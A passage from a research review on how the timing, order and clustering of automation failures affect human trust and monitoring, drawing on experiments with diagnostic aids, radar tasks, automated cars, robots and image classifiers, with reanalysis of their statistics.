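The spacecraft experiment is well suited to comparing first and second failures because it holds the timing constant. Within each row of the table, the final wrong diagnosis came at the same point in the session and after the same number of correct ones. Participants couldn't predict it, because the researchers had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks. It was the first failure for 44 people, and nine of them (20%) followed the wrong advice. Of the 44 who had already received a wrong diagnosis, two (5%) followed it.

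This is weak evidence for the performance claim. With one error fewer among the first 44 people and one more among the others, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. Most of the difference also comes from the half-hour sessions, where the counts were six and zero, compared with three and two after two hours. Perhaps the benefit of an earlier failure fades after 20 correct diagnoses. However, the people who had experienced an early failure kept checking almost everything for the whole two hours.

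Another experiment included a comparison group with no automation. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours. One of their tasks was to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. These students knew it would probably miss a few and that they were the backup. The aid missed one pair about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end. The other students searched for the same pairs unaided, and everyone had 90 seconds to find each one.

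| Group | First missed pair, about 15 minutes in | Second missed pair, near the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the aid | 28.2 seconds on average, found by 20 of 20 | 26.0 seconds on average, found by 15 of 20 |
| Without the aid | 14.1 seconds on average, found by 20 of 20 | 23.9 seconds on average, found by 16 of 20 |

The aided students took twice as long as the unaided ones to respond to the first failure, but the two groups did not differ significantly at the second. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the gap would be larger at the end of the session.

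The gap closed mainly because the unaided students became almost ten seconds slower. The aided students' average time hardly changed, and a quarter of them never found the second pair, so the closing gap doesn't by itself show that they learned from the first failure. If time on watch slowed them as much as it slowed the unaided students, they would have needed about 38 seconds at the end without any learning. They needed 26, which would be a sizeable benefit. But this assumes that two hours of watching tired both groups equally, which may be wrong because the aid had done most of the searching for its users.

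Much of the delay at the first failure came from a minority of people who responded very slowly. Response times were almost three times as spread out among students with the aid as among those without it, with a long tail of slow responses, so many of the aided students may have been about as quick as the unaided ones. Similarly, most drivers on the test track avoided the object.

In the radar task, three Xs occasionally replaced an aircraft's altitude on the screen, and the students had to report it. Anyone who kept scanning would notice the Xs quickly, so Thackray and Touchstone used the time to spot them as a measure of general scanning. This time did not differ between the groups or change over the two hours, and the groups rated their attentiveness and effort similarly. The aided students were therefore probably still looking around the screen but taking less care over comparing altitudes,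 the part of the job that the aid normally did for them. Eye tracking might have missed this difference in how carefully they compared altitudes.

The participants had only briefly experienced reliable service, because at most about five same-altitude pairs had come up in the session before the aid missed one. People can apparently start to rely on an aid within minutes. That fits the spacecraft experiment, in which six of 22 people followed a wrong diagnosis after only five correct ones.

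### What the first failure costs in trust

The students in the spacecraft task rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. In the two-hour group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth. In the group that received a wrong diagnosis at the start, trust was still clearly lower after five correct ones and recovered slowly over the next ten. It fell again after the second failure, but by less than after the first.

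Ordinary update rules also predict a smaller second drop, so this may not support the trust claim. For the user from the previous section who only counts successes and failures, a first failure after 20 successes would lower the estimate by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. If another failure had come before those 20 successes, the drop would be 0.038. The recency-weighted rule, with the same illustrative numbers as before, gives drops of 0.25 and 0.23. The second failure lowers the estimate slightly less under both rules, although neither gives the first failure special weight.

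The first drop would have to exceed the second by clearly more than this to show that being first matters in itself. The ratings are not well suited to that test because participants did not rate the aid until five diagnoses after the early failure, when some of their trust had probably returned.

A firmer result is that people kept checking the automation after their trust in it had recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for the trust lost in one early failure, yet the people who had experienced that failure were still looking up nearly every reading. A researcher who relied on trust ratings alone might have concluded that the failure's effects had worn off.

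### A failure of a different kind

The second failure was the same kind as the first in both the spacecraft task (another wrong diagnosis) and the radar task (another missed pair). On the road, the next failure may look quite different from the first.

Suppose a car drifts towards the lane marking after 15 minutes and the driver pulls it back. Fifteen minutes later, an object appears in the lane and the car keeps driving towards it. During the drift, the driver can see and feel the car moving off course. When the object appears, the car holds its lane and speed as it has for most of the drive, so the driver has to realise that it should be doing something else.

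The drift might make drivers more cautious in general, and a driver who looks up more often has a better chance of seeing the object. But the drivers who crashed on the test track were already looking at it. They needed to expect that the car would not avoid it, and a drift gives little reason to expect that, because a driver could sensibly conclude that the car is bad only at following lane markings.

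A steering drift and an object also call for different responses. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver with hands on the wheel might counter a sudden steering error by reflex, even though the hands-on-wheel rule had made no difference with the object. A driver who learned from a drift to keep hold of the wheel would be better prepared for another drift, but perhaps not for the object.

Noticing a hazard sooner doesn't always lead to earlier action either. In the larger of the two test-track experiments, drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier when the object was a dummy car than when it was a garbage bag, probably because the car was bigger, but they did not start to steer significantly earlier. So even if a first failure makes people quicker to notice hazards, they may still wait for the automation to respond.

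A direct test of transfer would give one group a drift and another group 15 uneventful minutes, then present both with the object. It would also matter whether the same drivers failed both times. If they did, the drift would mainly have identified drivers who supervise poorly, and the car could perhaps treat a failure to correct it as a warning sign. If drivers who had corrected the drift then hit the object, that would be better evidence that what people learn from one failure doesn't carry over to another.

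### Being first and being unexpected

A first failure is usually also a surprise, so it is hard to tell whether people respond poorly because it is the first or because it is unexpected. If surprise is the cause, people should respond well to a first failure they expect, and poorly to a second failure that follows a long enough period without failures.

Warning people that a system can fail does not seem to remove the surprise. The students in the spacecraft task knew that the aid was imperfect, and those in the radar task knew that they were the backup. Before the larger test-track experiment, all 60 drivers received detailed classroom training, and the researchers' examples of when drivers had to step in included objects in the lane. These people knew that a failure was possible, but they had no reason to expect one at that moment, and most had probably never seen one.

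A well-timed warning may make much more difference. Pipkorn describes another test-track experiment, in which the car did all the driving and issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver took back control and none collided. They responded about as well as they did after driving manually, so a period of reliable automation doesn't necessarily leave people unable to act. The comparison with the garbage bag is far from exact, though, because the early request gave drivers time to prepare and the automated periods were shorter than 15 minutes. Also, if the same drivers took part in several drives, the hazard was new to them only the first time.

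There is less evidence about second failures after long periods without failure. In the radar task, the second miss came about an hour and a half after the first, and the aided students were almost as slow the second time. In the spacecraft task, an earlier failure made little difference to the number of errors once 20 correct diagnoses had followed it. Both results fit the idea that a failure can become unexpected again, but tiredness could explain the radar result, and the spacecraft result rests on five errors among 44 people. Surprise also does not explain why fewer people followed a first wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five.

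Pipkorn and colleagues also cite work by Wickens and colleagues on rare events in aviation as evidence that people perform worse when automation fails after working well for a long time. If the main problem is that failures are rare, experiencing one would protect a driver only for a while. After enough trouble-free driving, an experienced driver could respond as badly to a third failure as a new driver does to a first. If the main problem is that the driver has never experienced a failure, the protection should last much longer, at least against failures of the same kind.

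## Early failures compared with late ones

In the spacecraft task, an early failure seems to have left people slightly better prepared for a later one, but it lowered their trust in the aid for a while. A late failure doesn't lower trust at the start, but it leaves users little time to regain it. Researchers who compared early and late failures disagree about which do more damage.

Some studies found that late failures reduced trust more than early ones. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, asked people to operate a robot that became unreliable at different points in a run. According to Ebinger and colleagues' summary, trust was lower after late failures. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, found the same with a simulated farm vehicle. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification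 Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, also found this, but only for serious mistakes.

In other experiments, however, early failures appeared more harmful than late ones. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) saw this pattern in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, where they asked participants about their trust during the run. Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, reached a similar conclusion with drivers in a French simulator. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) describes two experiments in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a predictive algorithm for longer than late ones did. Ebinger and colleagues found no difference between early and late failures.

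| Study | Task and sample | Position of the failures | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desai and colleagues, 2012 | Operating a robot with several autonomy modes | Periods of low reliability at different points in a run | Questionnaire after the run | Lower trust after late failures |
| Sanchez | Farm-vehicle simulator with an obstacle alarm; 60 younger and 60 older adults | 11 errors in the first half hour, the second half hour or throughout the hour | Ratings after the session | Lowest trust after second-half errors |
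| Freel and colleagues | Reviewing an image classifier online; 364 people | One error in 14 images: first, last, at a random point or never | Ratings after the last image | Severe error: lowest trust when it came last. Minor error: timing made little difference |
| Desai and colleagues, 2013 | Operating a robot | Drops in reliability early, midway or late | Changes in trust reported during the run, added up | Lower total after early failures |
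| Manchon and colleagues | 35-minute automated drive in a simulator; 61 drivers | One zigzag, after a minute or near the end | Ten ratings during the drive, questionnaire afterwards | Early zigzag held back the growth of trust |
| *When Algorithms Err* | Decisions with a predictive algorithm; two experiments | A substantial error early or late in use | Reliance after the error | Early: large, lasting loss. Late: smaller, brief loss. No significant timing effect when users had more control |
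| Ebinger and colleagues | Third of three automated drives in a simulator; 40 drivers | Two strong swerves, early or late in the drive | Percentage fall in trust from before to after a failure | 31% early, 35% late; no significant difference |

"Early" failures came at very different points in these studies. Freel and colleagues placed theirs on the first image, and Manchon and colleagues in the first minute of a first drive. Sanchez spread the early errors over half an hour, and the drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study had already completed two drives before the early failure.

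### A driving study that found no difference

In the third drive run by Ebinger and colleagues, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, a failure that was hard to overlook. The swerves came 4.3 and 9.4 kilometres into the route for half of the drivers, and 21.6 and 26.7 kilometres into it for the other half. The researchers asked the drivers over an intercom to rate their trust, including 10 and 90 seconds after a swerve.

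The researchers expected the early swerves to reduce trust more, because they thought that drivers who have used a system for longer should understand it better and that people lose less trust over a failure they can explain. The ratings did not support this. Trust fell by an average of 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.629).

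This experiment does not rule out a sizable effect of timing, because it had only 20 drivers in each group and they reacted very differently from one another. The 95% confidence interval for the early drop minus the late drop runs from about −19 to +12 percentage points. Late failures could therefore be a good deal more damaging than early ones, or early ones somewhat more damaging, and either would fit the data. By a rough calculation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 22 points, which is two-thirds of the average drop. Having the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about 90 drivers per group.

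In the early group, trust dropped significantly after the first swerve. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that it recovered fully, which means it did so within the roughly eleven minutes of driving that remained. They analysed recovery only in this group. The late group had about three minutes of driving left, too little to show a comparable recovery. Their finding about timing therefore concerns how far trust fell, and trust lost late in a drive might recover faster or more slowly than trust lost early.

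Monitoring changed faster than trust. Ebinger and colleagues tracked, minute by minute, how the drivers in the early group divided their gaze between the road and the video. The drivers looked at the road much more after the first failure, then went back to the video about as quickly as they had turned away from it. Their monitoring did not differ significantly between the start and end of the drive. They seem to have returned to the video while they still trusted the car less than before, although the researchers had expected the extra monitoring to fade slowly as trust recovered.

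The students in the spacecraft task did the reverse and kept checking nearly everything after their trust had recovered. Some of the difference may arise because the red light signaled when the students should check, whereas a driver has to give up the video to keep watching for another swerve. But one-minute averages from 19 drivers would probably not reveal a small lasting change in gaze, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

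### When people rate their trust

Ebinger and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two robot studies to how each measured trust. In the 2012 study, participants filled in a questionnaire after the run. In the 2013 study, they indicated during the run whether their trust had gone up or down, and the researchers added up the answers. By then, Desai and colleagues had become wary of ratings taken after a run. They wrote that such ratings hide changes during the run and are open to the primacy-recency effect, in which people give extra weight to the first and most recent events.

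Adding up the running trust scores introduces the same bias as averaging trust over a whole session. Yanco calls this total the area under the trust curve (AUTC) in *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides on this research. If a participant answers ten prompts, a point of trust lost at the second and never regained lowers nine of the running scores in the total, while a point lost at the ninth lowers only two. Ebinger and colleagues similarly object that the 2013 run ended before the ratings could capture the whole period of low trust after a late failure.

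(Yanco's own summary is more cautious than the usual one. It describes early drops in reliability as affecting trust differently from middle or late drops, which leaves open whether they do more harm.)

Ratings taken after the session tend to make late failures look worse, as in the earlier illustration where the choice of measure reversed the result. Sanchez's experiment shows how much this can matter when the overall error rate is fixed. For an hour, participants kept a drifting square centred on a screen by hand while an automated system warned them of deer in the vehicle's path. They could see outside only by holding down the space bar, which stopped them from working on the square. On every error schedule, the system made 11 errors in 240 fifteen-second periods, so it was right 95.4% of the time. Trust at the end was clearly lowest among people who met all the errors in the second half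 hour.

The simplest kind of recency effect, in which only the timing of the latest error matters, cannot explain the ratings. People who met errors throughout the hour and people who met them all in the second half both had their last error at minute 58, but the second-half group gave lower ratings. It also rated the system lower than people who met all their errors in the first half. The frequency of recent errors is a more likely explanation. During the last half hour, the system was right 90.8% of the time for the second-half group and 100% of the time for the first-half group. Sanchez also suggests that half an hour without errors had raised the second-half group's expectations, which would have made the later errors more of a shock.

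Participants also estimated how often the system had been right. Older adults gave lower estimates when the errors had come in the second half. Younger adults' estimates hardly depended on when the errors came, although their trust did. When estimating reliability, though not when rating trust, younger adults resembled the user who only counts successes and failures. Asking people how often a system fails may be a poor substitute for asking whether they trust it.

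Freel and colleagues asked people to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators and to review images that a classifier had labelled. The classifier made one error, which was always a false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. An earlier group of participants had sorted the possible errors into severe and minor. The average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

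| Kind of error | Error on the first image | Error on the last image | Error at a random point | No error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

The minor errors seem to have barely reduced trust in the classifier, so their timing could make little difference. Among severe errors, trust was lowest when the error came on the last image. In the military scenario, trust after a severe final error was significantly lower than in several other groups. However, Freel and colleagues do not list the difference between a severe first error and a severe last one among their significant results. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, runs from roughly zero to half a point. Their experiment is good evidence that severe errors can reduce trust, but rather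 weak evidence that late ones reduce it more than early ones.

Freel and colleagues attribute the low ratings after a late error to recency bias, but also note that a late error leaves little opportunity for trust to recover. People who saw the error first then watched the classifier get 13 images right. One of them described it as going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". People who saw the error last rated the classifier immediately afterwards, and their trust might have recovered with more use. A simple test would be to show them another 13 images it classified correctly before asking for ratings. If their trust then matched that of people who saw the error first, the late error would have done no lasting extra harm.

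Freel and colleagues cite work by Kahr for the idea that people may forgive an early mistake when the system performs reliably afterwards. A related paper, *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), examined how the timing of errors affects people's willingness to follow an AI's advice. Freel and colleagues also point out that a designer could exploit such forgiveness by arranging outputs so that a session ends with correct ones, which could raise users' trust without making the system more accurate.

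### When the failure is the user's first experience

The timing of the ratings explains the results of the robot studies fairly well, and probably those of Sanchez and of Freel and colleagues too. It explains the results of the French driving study less well.

Manchon and colleagues gave drivers five minutes of practice and then a motorway drive that was their first real experience of automated driving. The lane markings disappeared for 350 metres, and the car zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres until it detected them again. This happened after one minute for some drivers and near the end for others. Between those two points, the car correctly handled roadworks, a slow truck and a deer for all drivers, and every drive finished with an unplanned takeover request.

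In the early group, trust had risen by the next rating, six minutes after the zigzag, but it rose no further as the car handled the roadworks, the truck and the deer. In the late group, trust grew during the same events. Among drivers whose dashboard and cabin lights described the situation accurately, trust was 7.65 points higher in the late group on a scale from 0 to 100, after statistical adjustment for initial trust and for what had just happened. The gap was only about 3 points among drivers who experienced false alerts and missed detections.

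Much of the gap arises because, for most of the drive, the comparison is between people who have had a failure and people who haven't had one yet. In the same model, the estimated immediate loss of trust, relative to uneventful driving, is 17 points for an early zigzag and 26 points for a late one. A researcher who looked only at this drop might have concluded that the late failure was worse. The model also seems to treat each driver's ten ratings as independent observations, which would make small differences look more certain than they are.

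If recent failures reduced trust the most, the late groups should have finished with less trust than the early groups. Sanchez found this extra harm from late failures, but the questionnaire after the drive shows no sign of it. Among drivers who were distrustful at the start, average scores rose by 11 and 18 points in the two early groups, and by 25 and 30 points in the two late groups. Drivers who were trusting at the start mostly finished at similar levels whether the zigzag came early or late. With only seven to nine people in each of these groups, the pattern may be due to chance.

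An early failure may do lasting damage when the user has almost no other evidence about the system. *When Algorithms Err* supports this idea most directly, though its evidence concerns reliance rather than trust. When the algorithm made an error soon after people started using it, their reliance fell substantially and stayed low. When the error came after an extended period of use, reliance fell less and soon recovered. People must have kept making decisions after the late error for this recovery to be observed, so a session that ended too soon can't explain the result.

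A user who only counted successes and failures would also behave a little like this, and an early failure would lower that user's estimate of the system's reliability for some time. After two successes and a failure, the estimate is 0.60. Seven more successes raise it only to 0.83, still below the 0.90 that remains when the first failure comes after 17 successes. An early failure can therefore look worse during the first part of use without any special sensitivity to first impressions, but a difference that persisted after users had seen the same numbers of successes and failures would need another explanation.

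Lack of experience could also explain why Ebinger and colleagues found no difference. Counting the two earlier drives, their early group had used the automation for about 32 minutes before the first strong swerve and their late group for about 40, so the study did not really compare beginners with experienced users. Sanchez's participants also had prior experience of failures, having seen one miss and one false alarm in their practice session, and errors in the first half hour did no extra damage to their final trust.

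The results of Freel and colleagues fit less well. Participants who saw a minor error on the first image ended with trust no lower than usual. A severe first error did seem to have a lasting effect, because trust was still 0.42 points below the no-error level after 13 correct images. It is unknown whether the loss of trust from a late error would have faded sooner, since nobody in that group saw another image. Freel and colleagues also cite a robot experiment by Rossi and colleagues that had the opposite result, with severe errors reducing trust more at the beginning than at the end.

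The apparent effect of an early error can also depend on how long researchers wait before measuring trust. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* describes an experiment in which 68 people rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Trust dropped immediately and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. On such a curve, going from one good answer to two restores as much trust as going from eight to sixteen. Researchers who measured trust after a few questions would see a rapid recovery, but those interested in the last few points of trust might call the damage persistent. The experiment did not include a late error for comparison.

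A driver's understanding of the failure may matter too. Most of the French drivers could not explain the zigzag afterwards and were surprised to learn that the car needed lane markings. A driver who sees an unexplained failure in the first minute could conclude that the car is bad at driving, whereas the same zigzag looks more like an exception after half an hour of competent driving. Manchon and colleagues mention another experiment that fits this account, in which trust fell sharply after a malfunction in the middle of a drive and returned to its earlier level within minutes.

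None of these researchers varied the user's earlier experience separately from the timing of the failure. Ebinger and colleagues could have come close by adding a group that experienced the strong swerves two minutes into its first drive. If trust fell further or recovered more slowly in that group than among drivers who experienced the swerves two minutes into the third drive, the likely reason would be that the group was new to the system.

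### When users can choose how far to rely

The early error in *When Algorithms Err* had its lasting effect only under some conditions. When users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect on reliance. (It may still have had a small one.)

Control could matter because it lets people rely less on an algorithm after an error without abandoning it. Suppose a shop manager can only accept or reject an algorithm's sales forecast. After a bad forecast in the first week, she may reject all the later ones and pay little attention to how accurate they turn out to be. If she can average the forecast with her own guess, she might give it less weight for a while but keep using it. In the loop described by Lee and See, the early error would still reduce her trust, but she would keep seeing evidence that could restore it.

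The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study could take over whenever they wanted and look at the road as much or as little as they liked. This freedom could explain why the study found no effect of failure timing, but the drivers' long experience with the automation could explain it equally well.

Sanchez's participants could also decide how much to rely on the system, because they could look outside at any moment. People who met errors throughout the hour looked outside significantly more often than people who met them all in the first half. Sanchez reports no such difference between the first-half and second-half groups. Trust did differ between those two groups, however, so the timing of errors affected trust even though participants were free to check.

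The checking result should be interpreted with care because the count for the whole hour, like a session average, includes the first 30 minutes, when the second-half group had no errors to react to. The effect of the schedule also depended on the type of error. People who experienced misses checked more while the system was quiet, which was about three-quarters of the time, and people who experienced false alarms checked more when it gave a warning. Combining both kinds of checking in one total could easily hide an effect of timing.

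In the French study, drivers could choose between watching the road and using a tablet or phone, but the early zigzag still seems to have held back their trust. The robot operators in the 2012 study could switch between autonomy modes, but their trust still depended on when the robot became unreliable. Having such a choice therefore seems a reasonable explanation for differences in how much people rely on automation, but not for differences in how much they trust it.

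Other results from the robot research also suggest that trust and the use of control can change separately. Yanco reports that giving operators feedback did not change their trust but helped them divide control with the robot more effectively, though it also increased their workload. In the 2012 study, Desai and colleagues found that participants' trust was tied more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If that is right, people who take over after a late failure may lose trust partly because they had to step in. Giving them control would help them cope with the failure, but it could also lower the trust they report a few minutes later.

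## Runs of failures and changing reliability

Three failures in a row suggest to a user that the system has broken, or has met conditions it can't handle, and that the next attempt will probably fail too. Three scattered failures look like the ordinary error rate of a working system.

### What a run of failures implies

In an invented example, a working system fails at random on 10% of occasions. Before each occasion there is also a 1% chance that it breaks, after which it fails every time. A success therefore proves that it hasn't broken yet. A user who knew these numbers could draw the following conclusions.

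| Failures in a row since the last success | Chance that the system has broken | Chance that it fails next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 19% |
| 2 | 53% | 58% |
| 3 | 92% | 93% |

A working system has a probability of about 0.001 of producing three failures in a row. A breakdown just before the first failure has a probability of 0.01 and makes all three certain, so a breakdown is about ten times as likely to be the explanation. If the three failures had been separated by successes, the expected chance of another failure would have risen to 19% after each one and returned to 11% after the next success.

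This reasoning assumes that the system can break. If it can't, the chance of another failure stays at 10% however long the run. Short runs also happen by chance. When three failures fall at random among 20 occasions, at least two are adjacent 28% of the time, but all three are consecutive only 1.6% of the time. Over a thousand occasions, though, a system with a steady 10% failure rate would produce about one run of three by chance, so a user who picks out the worst stretch of a long record can easily mistake a chance run for a breakdown.

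A run of failures is good evidence of a lasting problem when a cause can persist from one occasion to the next, such as mud on a camera, and when chance would rarely produce such a run. The user also has to work out the source of the problem. If a car drifts three times on one stretch of road with faded lane markings, the user has good reason to expect a fourth drift on that stretch, but not on the next road.

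People can reliably infer a stable error rate from scattered failures only if conditions were much the same throughout. A car that fails at every tunnel entrance will fail at scattered times if the tunnels are far apart, but its average failure rate will be a poor guide to how likely it is to fail at the next tunnel.

People adjust to unannounced changes in reliability, but slowly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, re-examined three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 classifications for two of the groups. After each classification, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. On average, their estimates moved towards the true reliability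 but never fully caught up with it. The latest outcome had a large effect on the estimates, which suggests that the students did not give all past outcomes equal weight.

In one of the models that Strickland and colleagues set out to compare, people would be especially sensitive to runs of failures. Each person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of reliability, and relies on the slow one until its predictions are badly wrong. Suppose both estimates start at 0.90, and each outcome, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, moves the slow estimate 5% of the way towards that score and the fast one 40%. After three consecutive failures, the slow estimate is 0.77 and the fast one is 0.19. A person who switches to the fast estimate during a run would lose confidence abruptly, whereas scattered failures might never trigger the switch.

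### A run placed early, midway or late

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested whether errors harm trust more when they come in a run than when they are spread out. People worked with an automatic system on a CAPTCHA-recognition task. The system made a run of errors early in the task, in the middle, late or not at all. Runs reduced overall trust even when average reliability was the same, and trust was significantly lower with a late run than with none.

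The researchers explain this by the peak-end rule, the idea that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. The late run supports the idea that endings matter, but people had little chance to see the system recover, as with the late errors in Freel and colleagues' study. Since a run of failures may signal a breakdown, low trust at that point is reasonable even without a peak-end bias. If trust were still lower after an early or middle run followed by a long stretch of good performance, that would be better evidence that the most intense moment matters.

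Wang and colleagues advise developers to avoid runs of errors, especially late in an interaction. Fixing the causes of runs is worthwhile, but hiding a run that came from a lasting fault would be a mistake, because the user would go on trusting a broken system.

### Consecutive failures in video clips

In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 students watched clips of a simulated automated car, each about 26 seconds long. In the first ten clips, the car handled every situation for one group of students and failed in every situation for the other. The next 20 clips were in random order and included one, four or six failures. Each clip paused before the outcome so students could say whether they wanted to take over. After each of the 20 clips, they rated how much they trusted the car in that situation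 on six items, each scored from 1 to 7.

The random order produced 236 single failures, 58 pairs and 13 runs of three that the researchers could analyse. Trust was significantly lower during the failures than at the success just before, whether there were one, two or three of them. It rebounded significantly at the next success in every case except after runs of three among students who had begun with ten failures (p = 0.064), but there were only five such runs.

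These results don't show whether a run of failures reduces trust more than a single failure, because Ayoub and colleagues averaged the ratings within each run and did not compare runs of different lengths. A third failure might have lowered trust further, or the first might have caused nearly all of the drop.

Even after ten failures in a row, average trust rose from between 1.6 and 1.8 to between 3.3 and 3.9 one clip later. Part of this rebound comes from the wording of the questions, which asked about "this situation", so a student could give the car a good rating for stopping at a red light and still expect it to crash in the next clip.

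The students' decisions suggest that the opening run had a more lasting effect. In the 20 mixed clips, the first decisions of students who had started with ten failures matched the car's performance less often than those of students who had started with ten successes. Since the car handled most of these clips, a mismatch usually meant that the student wanted to take over unnecessarily. The students who had started with failures also changed their decisions more often after seeing what the car did. The number of failures in the 20 clips (one, four or six) made no significant difference to either measure.

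The students watched clips instead of driving, so they faced no danger and felt no movement, and they had nine seconds to decide while the picture stood still. After a crash, the next clip showed an undamaged car somewhere else. On a real drive, a fault such as a dirty camera would still be there at the next junction, so one success after three failures should reassure a driver less than it reassured these students. All of the failures but only a few of the successes happened in bad weather. A student who saw the car fail in fog and then succeed in sunshine could reasonably trust it again without changing their mind about how it handles fog.

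### Reliability that changes gradually

A system's reliability can also rise or fall by a few percentage points at a time, without producing a noticeable run. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), builds on an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which people's trust in an aid fell even though its reliability improved from 50% to 100% over 300 trials.

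Participants in that earlier experiment saw the aid's recommendation and then, for 1.2 seconds, a pattern of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. They had to say which colour was more common. The aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points every 50 trials for one group and fell at the same rate for the other. The researchers told everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary, but never showed them the right answers. Trust declined in both groups. In the improving group, it did not recover even during the last 50 trials, when the aid was always right.

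One explanation is that these people gave up on the aid before it became useful. With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Someone who learns to ignore it may never find out that it has improved, as in the loop Lee and See described. The aid's starting reliability seems to matter. When the laboratory gave another group an aid that started at 70%, trust rose as the aid improved and levelled off once it was perfect.

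But the participants can't have ignored the aid completely. In the group whose aid started at 50% reliability, answers became more accurate as the aid improved, and the researchers found that practice alone couldn't explain this. Even a participant who paid close attention could have missed much of the improvement. Suppose she would be right 70% of the time on her own. Her own judgments would match a 50% reliable aid's on half of the trials and a perfect aid's on 70% of them. Without knowing the right answers, she would think the perfect aid was wrong on 30% of trials.

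Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used the same steps in reliability but showed 80 people the answer after every trial, which should remove this difficulty. Trust still did not follow reliability in either direction. It stayed higher throughout in the group that had started with the reliable aid, although the analysis, like that of Manchon and colleagues, seems to treat repeated ratings by the same people as independent.

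| Experiment | Aid's reliability | Right answer shown | Trust over 300 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier Dalhousie experiment | 50% to 100%, or 100% to 50% | No | Fell in both groups |
| Its follow-up group | 70% to 100%, then steady | No | Rose, then levelled off |
| Holland and colleagues | 50% to 100%, or 100% to 50% | No | No significant change in either group |
| Holland and Neyedli | 50% to 100%, or 100% to 50% | After every trial | No significant change; higher in the group that started at 100% |

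Neither later experiment reproduced the fall in trust in the improving group, so that result is not dependable. In all three experiments that started at 50%, trust did not rise as the aid improved. Failure to see the improvement can't be the whole reason, because the feedback made it visible. People may have formed an opinion early and not revised it. The steps were also small. An improvement from 70% to 80% means two errors in ten trials instead of three, which is easy to overlook even with the answers on the screen.

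The students in the ship-classification experiments did revise their estimates, but the changes in reliability they saw were often larger and came all at once. They also estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time, whereas the Dalhousie participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust it. Trust and estimates of reliability can respond differently to the same record, as they did among Sanchez's younger participants.

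Holland and colleagues also measured how much people used the advice. Participants in their version answered first, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. The share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer rose by about two percentage points per block in the improving group and fell by about three in the worsening group. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence on a system can change without a change in trust.

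That may be right, but people could switch to the aid's answer more often when it is more reliable even if they had learned nothing about it. A person who is right 70% of the time is the one in error in only 30% of disagreements with a 50% reliable aid, but in all disagreements with a perfect one. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so they would probably give way more often to the better aid simply because a larger share of its disagreements come when they are unsure. Final accuracy is even weaker evidence of learning, because a person who followed the advice equally often throughout would still do better as the advice improved.

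### Constant and alternating reliability

People seem to monitor an automated system better when its reliability alternates between high and low. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report two experiments with 40 people on a simulated flight task. The automation's reliability either stayed constant or switched between a low and a high level every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting the automation's failures if its reliability was constant.

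*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel while the automation monitored four meters. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected 14 of them at its high reliability level and nine at its low level, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others. A green "OK" light stayed on throughout, so the automation's failures were silent.

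Half of the constant-reliability group always had the high level and half always had the low one. In the alternating group, half started at the high level and half at the low one. Both groups therefore averaged 4.5 failures per person in every block. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all 11 that followed. After the fourth block, the alternating group detected more than 80% of the failures, while the constant group's detection stayed low.

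A higher number of failures does not seem to explain the advantage. People whose automation had constantly low reliability faced seven failures in every block, more than the alternating group's average, yet they did not do significantly better than people with constantly high reliability, who faced two. Each of these subgroups probably had only about six people, so only a large difference would have shown up. Performance on the joystick and fuel tasks was similar across groups, so the alternating group didn't neglect those tasks to watch the meters either.

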